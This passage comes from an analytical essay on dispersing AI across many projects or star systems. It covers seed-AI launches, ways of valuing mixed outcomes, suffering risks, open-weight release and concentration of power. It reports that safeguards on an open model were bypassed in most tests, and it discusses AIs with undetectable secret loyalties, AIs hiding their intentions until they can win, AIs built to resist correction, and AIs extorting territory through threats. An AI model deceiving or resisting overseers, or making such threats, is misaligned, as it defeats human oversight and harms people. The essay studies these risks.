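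AIs that expand in different directions, as Turchin and Denkenberger proposed, would separate sooner. But two that left Earth in opposite directions at half the speed of light would still have to travel for about 12 billion years before they could stop without either ever being able to reach the other. All these figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that if it doesn't, the limits may not exist.

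### More settlements, more ways to destroy everything

Some of the dangers proposed for a settled galaxy don't require an enemy to travel and fight. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), by Jordan Stone, argues that settling many star systems multiplies the number of independent actors who could cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Its 2026 sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, lists the dangers Stone fears most: self-copying warships, ideas that ruin any civilisation that learns of them, faster-than-light travel, and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Stone guesses that at least half of such dangers are still undiscovered, and puts the chance that any are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation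 at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day.

The sequel quotes Ord's observation that, for risks with no defence, 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries of risk every century. If each of just a million settlements has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of setting off vacuum decay, the chance that at least one does so within 100,000 years is 63%. Twenty seed AIs would be far fewer actors, as long as each kept firm control of its territory. If their distant outposts developed different aims, the twenty could become millions of independent powers.

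One reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* is that civilisations could defend themselves against most of the dangers the paper describes, including self-copying warships, and that the rest depend on doubtful physics. Stone now agrees that defence has the advantage in space, but points out that this doesn't help against vacuum decay. So the dispute is mostly about physics that nobody understands yet, but even a small chance that Stone is right could matter a great deal.

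Speed alone would not protect probes from one another's disasters, even if they left in opposite directions at close to the speed of light. A bubble of vacuum decay that started 1 light year behind a probe moving at 99% of the speed of light would catch it in 100 years. Another reply is therefore mistaken in claiming that such probes would soon be safe because they would be moving apart at nearly twice the speed of light. The reply also suggests that the expansion of the universe could save a probe, which is true only if the probe has a lead of the length worked out above.

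Stone thinks the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations came to share the same values, or if people sent the same AI to every star. This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's proposal, which needs the AIs to differ so that they don't all fail together. Stone also considers an enforcer with more resources than any single settlement, but that would bring back the dominant power that many supporters of dispersal want to avoid. There may be a best number of settlements, enough to survive local disasters but few enough to watch, though nobody can calculate it yet.

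### What has to exist before the launch

Existing spacecraft are far too slow to put an AI out of reach. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres per second and would take roughly 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. If a seed AI left at that speed today, and a hostile AI sent a pursuer at half the speed of light a century later, the pursuer would catch up in about four days.

Faster ships would probably require the kind of AI that dispersal is supposed to protect against. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan depends on artificial intelligence and self-copying machines, which they expected people to have within a few thousand years. If the AI that designs the ships is trustworthy, its builders have much less need to scatter others. If it isn't, it could put copies of itself or the same hidden flaw in every ship. A hard takeoff would be worse, because the first AI might control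 the solar system before anyone had built a launcher.

This problem may be avoidable. Rapid spaceflight might need only limited AIs, each good at one kind of engineering and none able to take over. A soft takeoff could leave years in which people had those tools but no superintelligence existed. Builders could then send the seed AIs switched off and set them to start only on arrival, so that none developed near Earth. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even that much. Competition on Earth is a stronger reason to hurry, since a rival's AI could make the launch impossible.

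Such a launch might protect the benevolent AIs, but it would do little for the people who stayed behind. At Goertzel's 20% odds of benevolence, twenty seed AIs sent to stars about 10 light years away would include an average of sixteen that are not benevolent. Traveling at half the speed of light, any of these could reach Earth 20 years after deciding to return. The four benevolent ones would be just as far away, so none could reach Earth in time unless it anticipated the attack.

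## How to value a future shared by good and bad AIs

Suppose that distance does protect, and that each of twenty AIs permanently keeps an equal region of the universe. If each has a 20% chance of being benevolent, four regions will turn out good on average, which is 20% of the total. A single AI in charge of everything would have a 20% chance of making every region good, so the expected good share is again 20%. In general, if *K* of *n* regions are good, then

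E[*K*/*n*] = *np*/*n* = *p*.

The expected share is the same however many AIs there are, even if they tend to fail together.

Dispersal changes only the spread of outcomes. With one AI, the good share is either 0% or 100%. With twenty independent AIs, there is a 90% chance that between two and seven regions are good, a 1% chance that none are, and less than a 0.1% chance that more than half are. Whether this is better depends on how value grows with the good share. The table uses a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best.

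| How to value the outcome | One AI | Twenty independent AIs |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the good share | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| By the square root of the good share | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| One good region is enough | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Any terrible region is intolerable, and every failure is terrible | 0.20 | almost 0 |

A single AI secures either all of the possible value or none of it, so its value in each row is its chance of being benevolent. The right-hand column shows how reliable a single AI must be to match twenty unreliable ones. Someone who uses the square root should prefer one AI with a 50% chance to twenty with a 20% chance each, while someone satisfied with one good region should prefer the twenty.

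The gains depend on the AIs succeeding or failing independently. If all twenty AIs share a method that has a 25% chance of being sound, and 80% of them succeed when it is sound, the square-root value is only 0.22.

### Value in proportion to size

According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the research group Forethought, Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* argued that utilitarians who add up well-being and are neutral about risk should put reducing existential risk above everything else. An existential risk threatens the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. If value adds up, a happy life counts for as much whatever is happening in other galaxies, so the twentieth good region is worth as much as the first. Dispersal then has no advantage over a single AI, and any loss from keeping the regions apart makes it slightly worse.

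Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Whether this favours dispersal depends on how large a good share counts as OK. With twenty AIs, there is a 37% chance that at least a quarter of the regions are good and a 0.3% chance that at least half are. With a single AI, both chances are 20%. Losing four-fifths of the universe is arguably drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, so Bostrom's rule may count against dispersal.

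Forethought objects that Maxipok ignores how good the future is once people have avoided catastrophe. If catastrophe means having no good region, replacing one AI with twenty raises the chance of avoiding it by 79 percentage points, a gain of 0.79 on the table's scale. But the average good share in the futures that avoid it falls from 100% to about 20%, a loss of 0.79. Under Maxipok, only the gain counts. Bostrom himself thought the concept of existential risk most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, but dispersal mostly produces futures in between.

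Adding up value has its own uncomfortable consequence. Someone who values futures in proportion to their size should prefer a 0.1% chance of a sufficiently large good future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee that a hundred billion people will live free, peaceful and wonderfully happy lives. Most people would refuse that gamble, and many would also rather have a guaranteed fifth of the universe than a 20% chance of all of it.

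### Diminishing returns

A square-root valuation reflects that reluctance to gamble. One good region out of twenty is worth about 22% as much as twenty good regions, and quadrupling the good share doubles its value. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay from Drexler's newsletter, suggests that a logarithmic scale is often more appropriate for large quantities of resources. On that scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

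Dispersal looks better still if value grows with the logarithm of the good share. Suppose that a good share of one millionth or less is worth nothing and that each tenfold increase above that adds a sixth of the maximum value. Twenty AIs then have an expected value of 0.87, compared with 0.20 for one. The argument from money is only suggestive, though. A second million dollars does less for someone because the first has already met most of their needs, whereas people in a second good region would have needs of their own.

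Diminishing returns also make the value of a region depend on what exists elsewhere, including ancient societies and aliens. Forethought finds it absurd that these should affect what people ought to do today. Counting them could also remove nearly all the benefit of dispersal. Suppose alien civilisations already contain a thousand times as much good as humanity's whole territory could. Humanity can then make only a small difference to the total, and the value curve is almost straight over that small range. By the square-root rule, dispersal would raise the expected gain by about 0.02% instead of more than doubling it.

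One way round this is to apply diminishing returns only to the difference that humanity makes. But Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that such a view can rank one option above another even when the second gives a better chance of reaching every level of total value. It is hard to see why someone who cares about how well the universe goes would choose that way.

### When one good region is enough

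Some views go further and put an upper limit on value. If a flourishing society around one star can come close to that limit, a region with a twentieth of the 20 billion reachable galaxies certainly can. On such a view, Goertzel's formula for the probability of at least one success measures almost exactly what matters, provided the other regions contain nothing bad.

Turchin and Denkenberger rank outcomes by human well-being, from the survival of a single person, perhaps as a computer upload, to a good so great that people today cannot imagine it. They reject outcomes in which only one person or a small group survives. By that standard, a good region where a distant AI looked after a few refugees would not be enough, even if the AI were perfectly benevolent. Anyone mainly concerned about the people now on Earth would also want to know which AI controlled Earth.

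The other nineteen regions are a more serious problem, because badness may have no matching limit. Making a wonderful society ten times as large does not seem to make it ten times better, but making a hell ten times as large does seem to make it about ten times worse. The result depends on how one combines good and bad. Forethought considers two methods:

- If one subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit, a million galaxies of happiness cancel a million galaxies of misery. One more utopia around a single star then turns a worthless future into an excellent one, which seems wrong.
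- If one applies separate limits to good and bad, a single star system full of misery can spoil a universe otherwise full of happy beings. Dispersal at 20% odds leaves an average of sixteen failed regions, and misery in even a tiny part of one could be enough.

### What a failed AI does with its region

An AI that fails might destroy everything in its region, including itself. This is less bad if the region is still habitable, because other AIs can move in. Suppose that each AI has a 20% chance of being benevolent, a 40% chance of leaving its region empty and a 40% chance of staying there without caring about people. If the survivors divide the empty regions equally, benevolent AIs get an average of one-third of the universe. A single AI would have no neighbours to replace it, so the expected benevolent share would stay at 20%. In this case, dispersal raises the expected benevolent share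 as well as narrowing the spread of outcomes.

An indifferent AI might instead fill its region with paperclips or something equally worthless. That would be a vast waste but would not in itself hurt anyone after the takeover. But Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, explain how such an AI could cause suffering even if suffering is not its goal. It might need huge numbers of worker programs, and pain might be an efficient way to control them, as it apparently was in the evolution of animals. It might also simulate conscious people to study their psychology, then delete them. We can't say how common this would be, because nobody knows how simple a program can be and still suffer.

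Even a well-meaning AI could do some of this. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. A utilitarian AI that accepted this figure might use suffering workers because designing painless ones would take too long. An AI's benevolence therefore only partly determines whether its region contains suffering.

If one failure in ten causes vast suffering, twenty independent AIs have an 81% chance of causing it at least once, compared with 8% for a single AI.

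### Suffering that nothing makes up for

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering far exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history. One bad region could easily contain that much. Sotala and Gloor describe several reasons preventing such suffering might matter more than creating happiness. One is that perhaps no number of happy lives can compensate for torture, an idea they find in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness requires the misery of one child. Another is the view that it is good to make existing people happy but not especially good to create new happy people. On that view, preventing the sixteen miserable regions would matter much more than creating the four good ones.

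*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes a "flawed paradise" in which 99% of people thrive and 1% live in constant misery. People who give most weight to creating good things would rank it close to a perfect paradise. Those who give somewhat more weight to preventing bad things might rank it no higher than today's world continuing unchanged, and those who care only about preventing suffering would rank it much lower.

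None of this shows that twenty AIs are worse than one, because the expected amount of suffering is the same in both cases, by the same arithmetic as for the good share. Suffering is less likely with one AI, but if it happens, it fills the whole universe. Dispersal is worse only if a hell in one region is about as bad as a hell in all twenty. That is hard to accept, since the people in the other nineteen regions have as strong a claim to escape misery as anyone. So a person who wants to minimise total suffering has good reason to oppose building such AIs, but no special reason to prefer a single one.

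Opposition to building any seed AIs can also go too far. Forethought calculates that if goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the worst possible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make human survival bad on average, and promoting extinction might become one of the best things to do. Most people take this as a reason to doubt that view of value.

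Classical utilitarians avoid that conclusion by weighing happiness and suffering equally. At 20% odds of success, they should favour building the AIs if fewer than a quarter of the failures are as bad as a success is good. Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, argues that a civilisation that wants happiness could design its region to produce as much of it as possible, while few would do the same for suffering. One region built for happiness might therefore outweigh several where suffering was only a by-product.

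People with almost any of these values could support making AIs less likely to cause suffering when they fail, because the good regions would lose nothing. Cutting the proportion of failures that cause vast suffering from one in ten to one in a hundred may also be easier than making the AIs benevolent.

### Different values as a hedge

Builders might also succeed technically and still give an AI the wrong values. For example, future societies could ban some of the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or fill the universe with nearly identical lives even though diversity mattered. Giving different AIs different values protects against everyone making the same mistake.

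Giving the AIs different moral views protects against total failure but can lower the expected share of good regions. Suppose that exactly one of five moral views is right, that one has a 40% chance of being right and that the others have 15% each. If all twenty AIs follow the most likely view, the expected good share is 40%. If four AIs follow each view, exactly 20% of the regions turn out good. Putting every AI behind the most likely view is therefore better if the goal is to maximize total expected value, but variety is better if one good region is enough, because it raises the chance of getting one from 40% to 100%.

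Forethought offers a model in which variety looks more useful. In it, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future achieves only 3% of the possible value, because one low score makes the whole product low. Twenty regions that score independently would also average 3%, but the best of them would typically reach about 17%. If the others recognised that it was better and were willing to copy it, the whole universe would benefit. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to copy it, and regions too far apart to communicate would be unable to.

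It is also uncertain which of the four valuations is right. If each gets equal weight on the table's scale, dispersal is better on average by about 0.2. But dispersal is worse if the stakes are more than about five times as high on the view that any terrible region is intolerable. Philosophers don't agree on how to compare stakes between moral theories, and Forethought shows that different methods can reverse the ranking of two options.

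### Trade and threats between regions

Trade could make the good AIs' share of the future worth more than its size suggests. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which one group wants a pleasant society in the Milky Way and another wants as many galaxies as possible, so both can get nearly everything they want. Benevolent AIs might likewise give up distant galaxies in exchange for Earth. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that agents with different values, including people who want to reduce suffering, may do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. In such a deal, an indifferent AI might give up little by, for example, switching to painless workers.

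Trade helps much less if both sides want as much territory as possible. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* estimates that two such owners could at best double what each gets, and only by finding something that serves both purposes almost perfectly. Larger gains are possible if many owners share a minor concern. Suppose each of twenty AIs values human flourishing a tenth as much as its own project. If all devote their regions to flourishing, each gets twenty times a tenth, or twice what it would get from its own project. If they value flourishing only a hundredth as much, twenty AIs are too few for the deal to benefit them. Each would also prefer to let the others contribute while it pursued its own project, and distance would make such a deal hard to enforce.

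Contact also makes threats possible. An AI that does not care about suffering could threaten to create it unless a benevolent AI gave up territory, and the threat would work because the benevolent AI does care. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes deliberate harm of this kind from suffering that is a side effect of other goals. If sixteen AIs each used 1% of their regions to carry out threats, the total would be 16% of one region. But anyone who counts suffering a hundred times as heavily as happiness would judge that suffering to outweigh the happiness of four good regions by four to one. Complete isolation would prevent such threats, since an AI gains nothing by threatening someone who can never hear of it, but it would also rule out any deal to reduce the suffering in the failed regions.

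## Open release and the number of AI projects today

In December 2015, almost twelve years after Goertzel's message, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others adopted a version of the same idea when they founded OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and promised to make its work freely available. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* quotes an interview that Altman and Musk gave to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that one school of thought wants many AIs and another wants few, and added, "We think probably many is good." When Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI that went wrong, or fell into the wrong hands, with nothing to oppose it.

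Altman's argument starts from better odds than Goertzel's because it relies on good people instead of good AIs. If every AI does what its owner wants, the chance that an AI acts well equals the share of owners who mean well. If one owner in a thousand is bad, a million owners include 1,000 bad ones and 999,000 others who can oppose them. Mutual restraint could work well at those odds, as long as attack isn't much easier than defence. But this works only if the AIs obey their owners. If a flaw makes them pursue something else, the owners' good intentions don't help, and copies of one published AI would probably all have the same flaw.

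### The most careless user

Alexander answered with a parable set in the 1920s, in which a group of people fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can make from Model T Ford parts, though a small mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere. The group sends instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

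He then described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. Dr. Amoral works faster, so Dr. Good can win only by having the best researchers. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral no longer needs those researchers. Openness therefore lets the most careless developer in the world determine how fast AI is developed.

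The effect grows quickly with the number of people who can use a published design. Suppose each would wait ten years on average before using it, and the waits vary randomly, like the decay times of radioactive atoms. On average, the first of ten people would then use it after one year, and the first of a hundred after about five weeks. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the outcome depends on the most impatient person rather than the most optimistic.

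Scott Alexander's conclusion on Slate Star Codex depended on takeoff speed and on how hard AIs are to control. He agreed that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness stops anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. But in a hard takeoff, he argued, there is little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controls the AIs, so giving everyone their own achieves little.

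He also thought the founders exaggerated the danger of monopoly. People once feared that Microsoft would control computing, and then Apple and Google overtook it. A company that slowly gained enough power to threaten the state would face regulators long before it succeeded. A company that gained that power too fast for regulators to notice would be in a hard takeoff, where openness is most dangerous. This is a strong argument about companies, but it depends on the state opposing whoever is gathering power, so it doesn't cover a government that controls the AI itself.

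### How OpenAI became less open

In January 2016, within weeks of Alexander's essay, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led its research, discussed it in an email to Musk. Sutskever accepted that if takeoff was hard and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came nearer. The "open" in the company's name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and OpenAI could keep the science to itself. He favoured sharing for the time being, partly to help recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued the company for abandoning its mission.

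Bostrom analysed the question more fully in a 2017 paper on the strategic effects of openness. He separately considered openness about source code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals, because their effects differ. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, since it spreads useful technology. He worried most about the period just before advanced AI. A team with a twelve-month lead can spend up to twelve months on safety and still finish first. If publishing its code and research cuts that lead to one month, the team will lose the race if it takes any precaution that delays it by more than a month.

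The answer also depended on whom one wants to benefit. Openness probably speeds up AI, which matters a great deal to people who might otherwise die before AI can help them. Someone concerned with all future generations has less reason to hurry and more reason to want the leading project to be careful. Openness about safety methods and goals seemed good to Bostrom on either view, because rivals can copy precautions and outsiders can object to bad plans. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted outside criticism, but Bostrom's distinctions suggest that a project can get much of it without publishing a working AI.

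Altman's position moved the same way. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), he still wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and control over it to be widely shared, but he said the company had been wrong to think it should release everything. He also warned that month that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could cause grievous harm (Fortune, 2023). By July 2024, he argued that the nations and technologists in the lead had a responsibility to ensure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed (Fortune, 2024). His main fear was now that the wrong side would have a dominant AI, whereas in 2015 he had feared any single dominant AI. Musk, who founded a rival company in 2023, said he didn't want a "unipolar world" in which one company dominates. A few competing companies would be enough to prevent that, even if most people had no AI of their own.

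OpenAI has since partly returned to open release. In August 2025 it published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b. Two days later it released GPT-5 without publishing its weights. GPT-5 scores nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b on an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks. In 2026 OpenAI signed a letter supporting open weights, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred other companies.

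### How far behind open models are

If the best closed model can do something dangerous today, the lag between closed and open models is roughly how long people have to prepare before anyone can download a model that does the same. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of this lag, including Barry's estimate for cyber abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an estimate by the British government's AISI, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

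| What the researchers measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber abilities, AISI's estimate of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber abilities, Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

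The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the usual figures overstate open models' abilities, since developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally. However, AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed, and it thought its tests might slightly underestimate open models. About half a year is a reasonable summary of the lag, but a plan that fails if the lag is only four months would be reckless.

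The leading closed developer's closest rivals are other closed developers, so it could lose its lead if it stopped for half a year, even though open models are about that far behind. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models in early 2026 trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that spring were within about 2 points of each other, less than the uncertainty in the scores. Most of the pressure that Bostrom feared therefore seems to come from a handful of companies that publish little, and banning open weights would not remove it.

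Anthropic has tried to use the lag between closed and open models for defence. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in April 2026. It restricted access because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities.

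Those months were useful, but users aren't protected from a flaw until they install the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. Defenders can therefore lose part of their head start when they publish a fix.

### Whether safeguards survive

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers trains it to refuse harmful requests, uses other programs to watch for misuse, and can close an account or repair a fault. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the first of these protections, the refusal training, and can then train the model further.

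The training gives little protection against a determined user. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed every time against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this result. But the chairmen of two US congressional committees reached a similar conclusion in a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They put the cost of removing an open model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

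In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, worked with AISI on a longer-lasting protection. They removed documents containing certain dangerous facts from the training data, so the models never learned those facts. This protection withstood far more retraining than ordinary refusals do, because there was little knowledge to restore. However, the models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. The method also suits specialised knowledge better than a general skill such as programming, which nobody could remove without ruining the model for honest users.

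Seed AIs are easy to modify, which undermines the calculation behind dispersal. Goertzel's *p* applies to an AI as its builder made it. Once the AI is published, anyone with a copy can change its aims before running it, so even an AI with a 99.99% chance of being benevolent could be turned into a harmful one. A builder could try to design an AI that resists such changes, but then nobody could correct the builder's mistakes, and correction by many outsiders is one of the main reasons to publish.

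### One design, many owners

The seven-month House investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models shows how far open models have already spread. The committees received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), models that Airbnb adapted from Alibaba's Qwen family help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use the models.

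The chairmen compared this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove. They thought AI would be harder to remove, because people can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing where it came from. DoorDash estimated that replacing one such model could take six months. Both chairmen are Republicans who want American companies to have alternatives to Chinese technology. Part of their evidence is classified, so outsiders can't check how serious the security risks are. Their account of how companies use the models is easier to trust, because it comes from the companies.

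Copying has added far more owners than designs. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited by longform.social, reports that programmers had made over 100,000 models from the Qwen family alone, and that in late 2025 seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, came from Chinese laboratories. The Qwen derivatives are far from independent attempts, since a flaw in the original may persist in most of them.

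Publication therefore adds little to the chance that at least one AI is good, but it raises the chance that at least one owner attempts something catastrophic, because the owners' intentions vary independently. If each of a million owners has a one-in-100,000 chance of making such an attempt, the chance that at least one does is 99.995%.

Nobody can undo a release, either. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. This gives developers a reason to wait even if they think a model is probably safe. Suppose publishing a model is worth 10 if it is harmless and −100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Publishing at once has an expected value of 4.5. If six months of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting has an expected value of about 8.6. But if a rival publishes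 an equally capable model in the meantime, the developer loses part of the benefit without preventing the harm.

The permanence of open release also has advantages. A company that has downloaded a model can rely on it, because the developer can't change it, raise its price or switch it off. But this applies only to models that are already public. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If the few organisations that can train such models stop publishing them, everyone else will be limited to those already released.

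### Waiting for a warning

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and was less worried. He explained that in 2015 people did not yet understand the importance of scale and expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak. Anyone with a copy could have become a leading laboratory. Instead, people who download a model can use it but lack the computing power to improve on it.

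He is now neutral about open weights, though he doubts they can last. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists are not undermining a solution that the big companies already have. If the companies do find one, he expects their AIs to be about six months ahead of the open ones, which gives them time to warn people and prepare. He expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers even after that. This is a version of Altman's argument from 2015, with a few strong AIs in place of many equal ones. It works only if an aligned AI has the lead and its owners use that lead for defence instead of for their next product.

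Alexander expects governments to act against misuse because, although they dislike preparing for disasters, they react strongly after the first one. He expects AI to make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and frighten governments into banning open weights. He would save his own side's influence for preventing an AI takeover, which he thinks would come without warning because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

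The time available for such a reaction depends on the speed of progress. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings, which would take four and a half years at six months each but only nine months at one month each. Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare that none might happen in that time. A ban also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. The danger would remain at the level of the best model published before the law took effect, so society would have to be able to live with that level permanently.

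There may already have been a small warning. The House Homeland Security Committee describes public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026 using an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Weeks later, the two chairmen called for a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt. If Congress followed this advice, there would be more open models, the opposite of what Alexander predicts. It would probably take a much more harmful attack to test his prediction properly.

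### The fear of concentrated power

The best argument for openness is still the one OpenAI started with, that advanced AI could give a few people more power than anyone has ever had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, told Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies lead, and each runs a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, then about ten minds would decide almost everything. Nobody can reliably choose those minds' values yet, because nobody has solved alignment. Once somebody does, the people who run the companies could choose those values for everyone.

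Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. AIs that could do these people's work would remove that safeguard. In 2025, researchers at Forethought described how a small group might use such AIs to seize power. They were especially worried about AI workers loyal to one leader, AIs with secret loyalties that inspectors can't find, and leaders with sole access to the strongest systems. A secret loyalty would be particularly dangerous because every copy of the model would have it.

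Such a regime might also last. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died, when the economy fell behind those of neighbouring countries or when the army changed sides. A ruler with obedient AIs and no rivals might face none of these pressures. In 2015 Alexander rightly judged that rule by a technology executive would be far less bad than human extinction, but a permanent tyranny could still destroy most of what makes the future worth having. Such a tyranny may also be more likely than extinction, since it requires only obedient AIs and an ambitious person.

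Keeping AI models closed does not ensure that they stay in trusted hands, either. Kokotajlo says that security experts at major laboratories assume the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated the laboratories and could take what it wanted. Limiting AI development to one project might therefore lead to a second project run by whoever stole from the first.

People can also come to rely for their work on an AI whose owner can change the rules at any time. Astral Codex Ten compares people in this position to corporate serfs, as opposed to free yeomen. Open weights protect well against this, because customers can leave a company that treats them badly, but they protect less well against a seizure of power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A citizen with one H100 and a six-month-old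 model has less than a millionth of that computing power. Other companies, courts and armed forces with strong AIs of their own would be a much more effective check, and they could have those AIs without anyone publishing weights.

### A few supervised projects

Several writers have looked for an arrangement between one project and thousands. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories that would work on safe AIs that could defend humanity against dangerous ones. Democratic governments would oversee the laboratories jointly. Bengio wanted several laboratories so that no single government or director could take control, and so that the others could respond if one lost control of its AI. The laboratories would keep their most sensitive results secret, since an attacker could learn from published defences.

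This keeps the useful part of Waser's idea, in which separate AIs catch one another's mistakes, and adds people who can choose and inspect the members. Because the laboratories would share goals and supervisors, they would not race in the usual way, so the model of racing teams gives less reason to worry about their number. But shared supervisors might also impose the same safety method on every laboratory, and then all of them could fail together, as if they were one project. To avoid this, the governments would have to fund methods they thought second-best.

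Forethought asked in 2024 whether the West should combine its AGI projects into one. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China and intensify the race between China and the West. The effect on security was unclear, because a single project is easier to guard but also a more attractive target. Forethought leaned against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, and thought it more useful to improve safeguards, whether or not the projects merged, than to campaign for a particular number of projects.

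An example shows why it is hard to choose between one AI project and several. Suppose that a single project has a 10% chance of an AI disaster and, if it avoids one, a 20% chance that its leaders seize power. Four projects have a 20% chance of disaster because they race, but only a 5% chance of a seizure if they avoid one. The single project ends well 72% of the time and the four projects 76%. If better oversight cuts the single project's chance of a seizure to 15%, it ends well 76.5% of the time, slightly more often than the four. The choice also depends on values. With the original numbers, someone who thinks that a disaster is worth nothing and life under a tyranny is half as good as a free future would prefer the single project, by 81% to 78%. Nobody knows the real figures to within a few percentage points, so Forethought's advice to improve both arrangements is sensible.

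Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubted in a 2023 essay that a world of many roughly equal AIs would stay balanced. Ethereum's developers had tried to spread control of the network among many people and several independent programs, and he had seen control constantly drift back towards concentration. He recommended accelerating technologies that favour defence and that people can use without a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines and more secure software.

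Buterin's approach lowers *h*, the chance that a bad AI causes a catastrophe, without changing the number of AIs. Defensive work is useful whether supporters or critics of open release are right. It would probably do much less against a superintelligence, which could look for a kind of attack that nobody had prepared for.

### How far computing power limits dispersal

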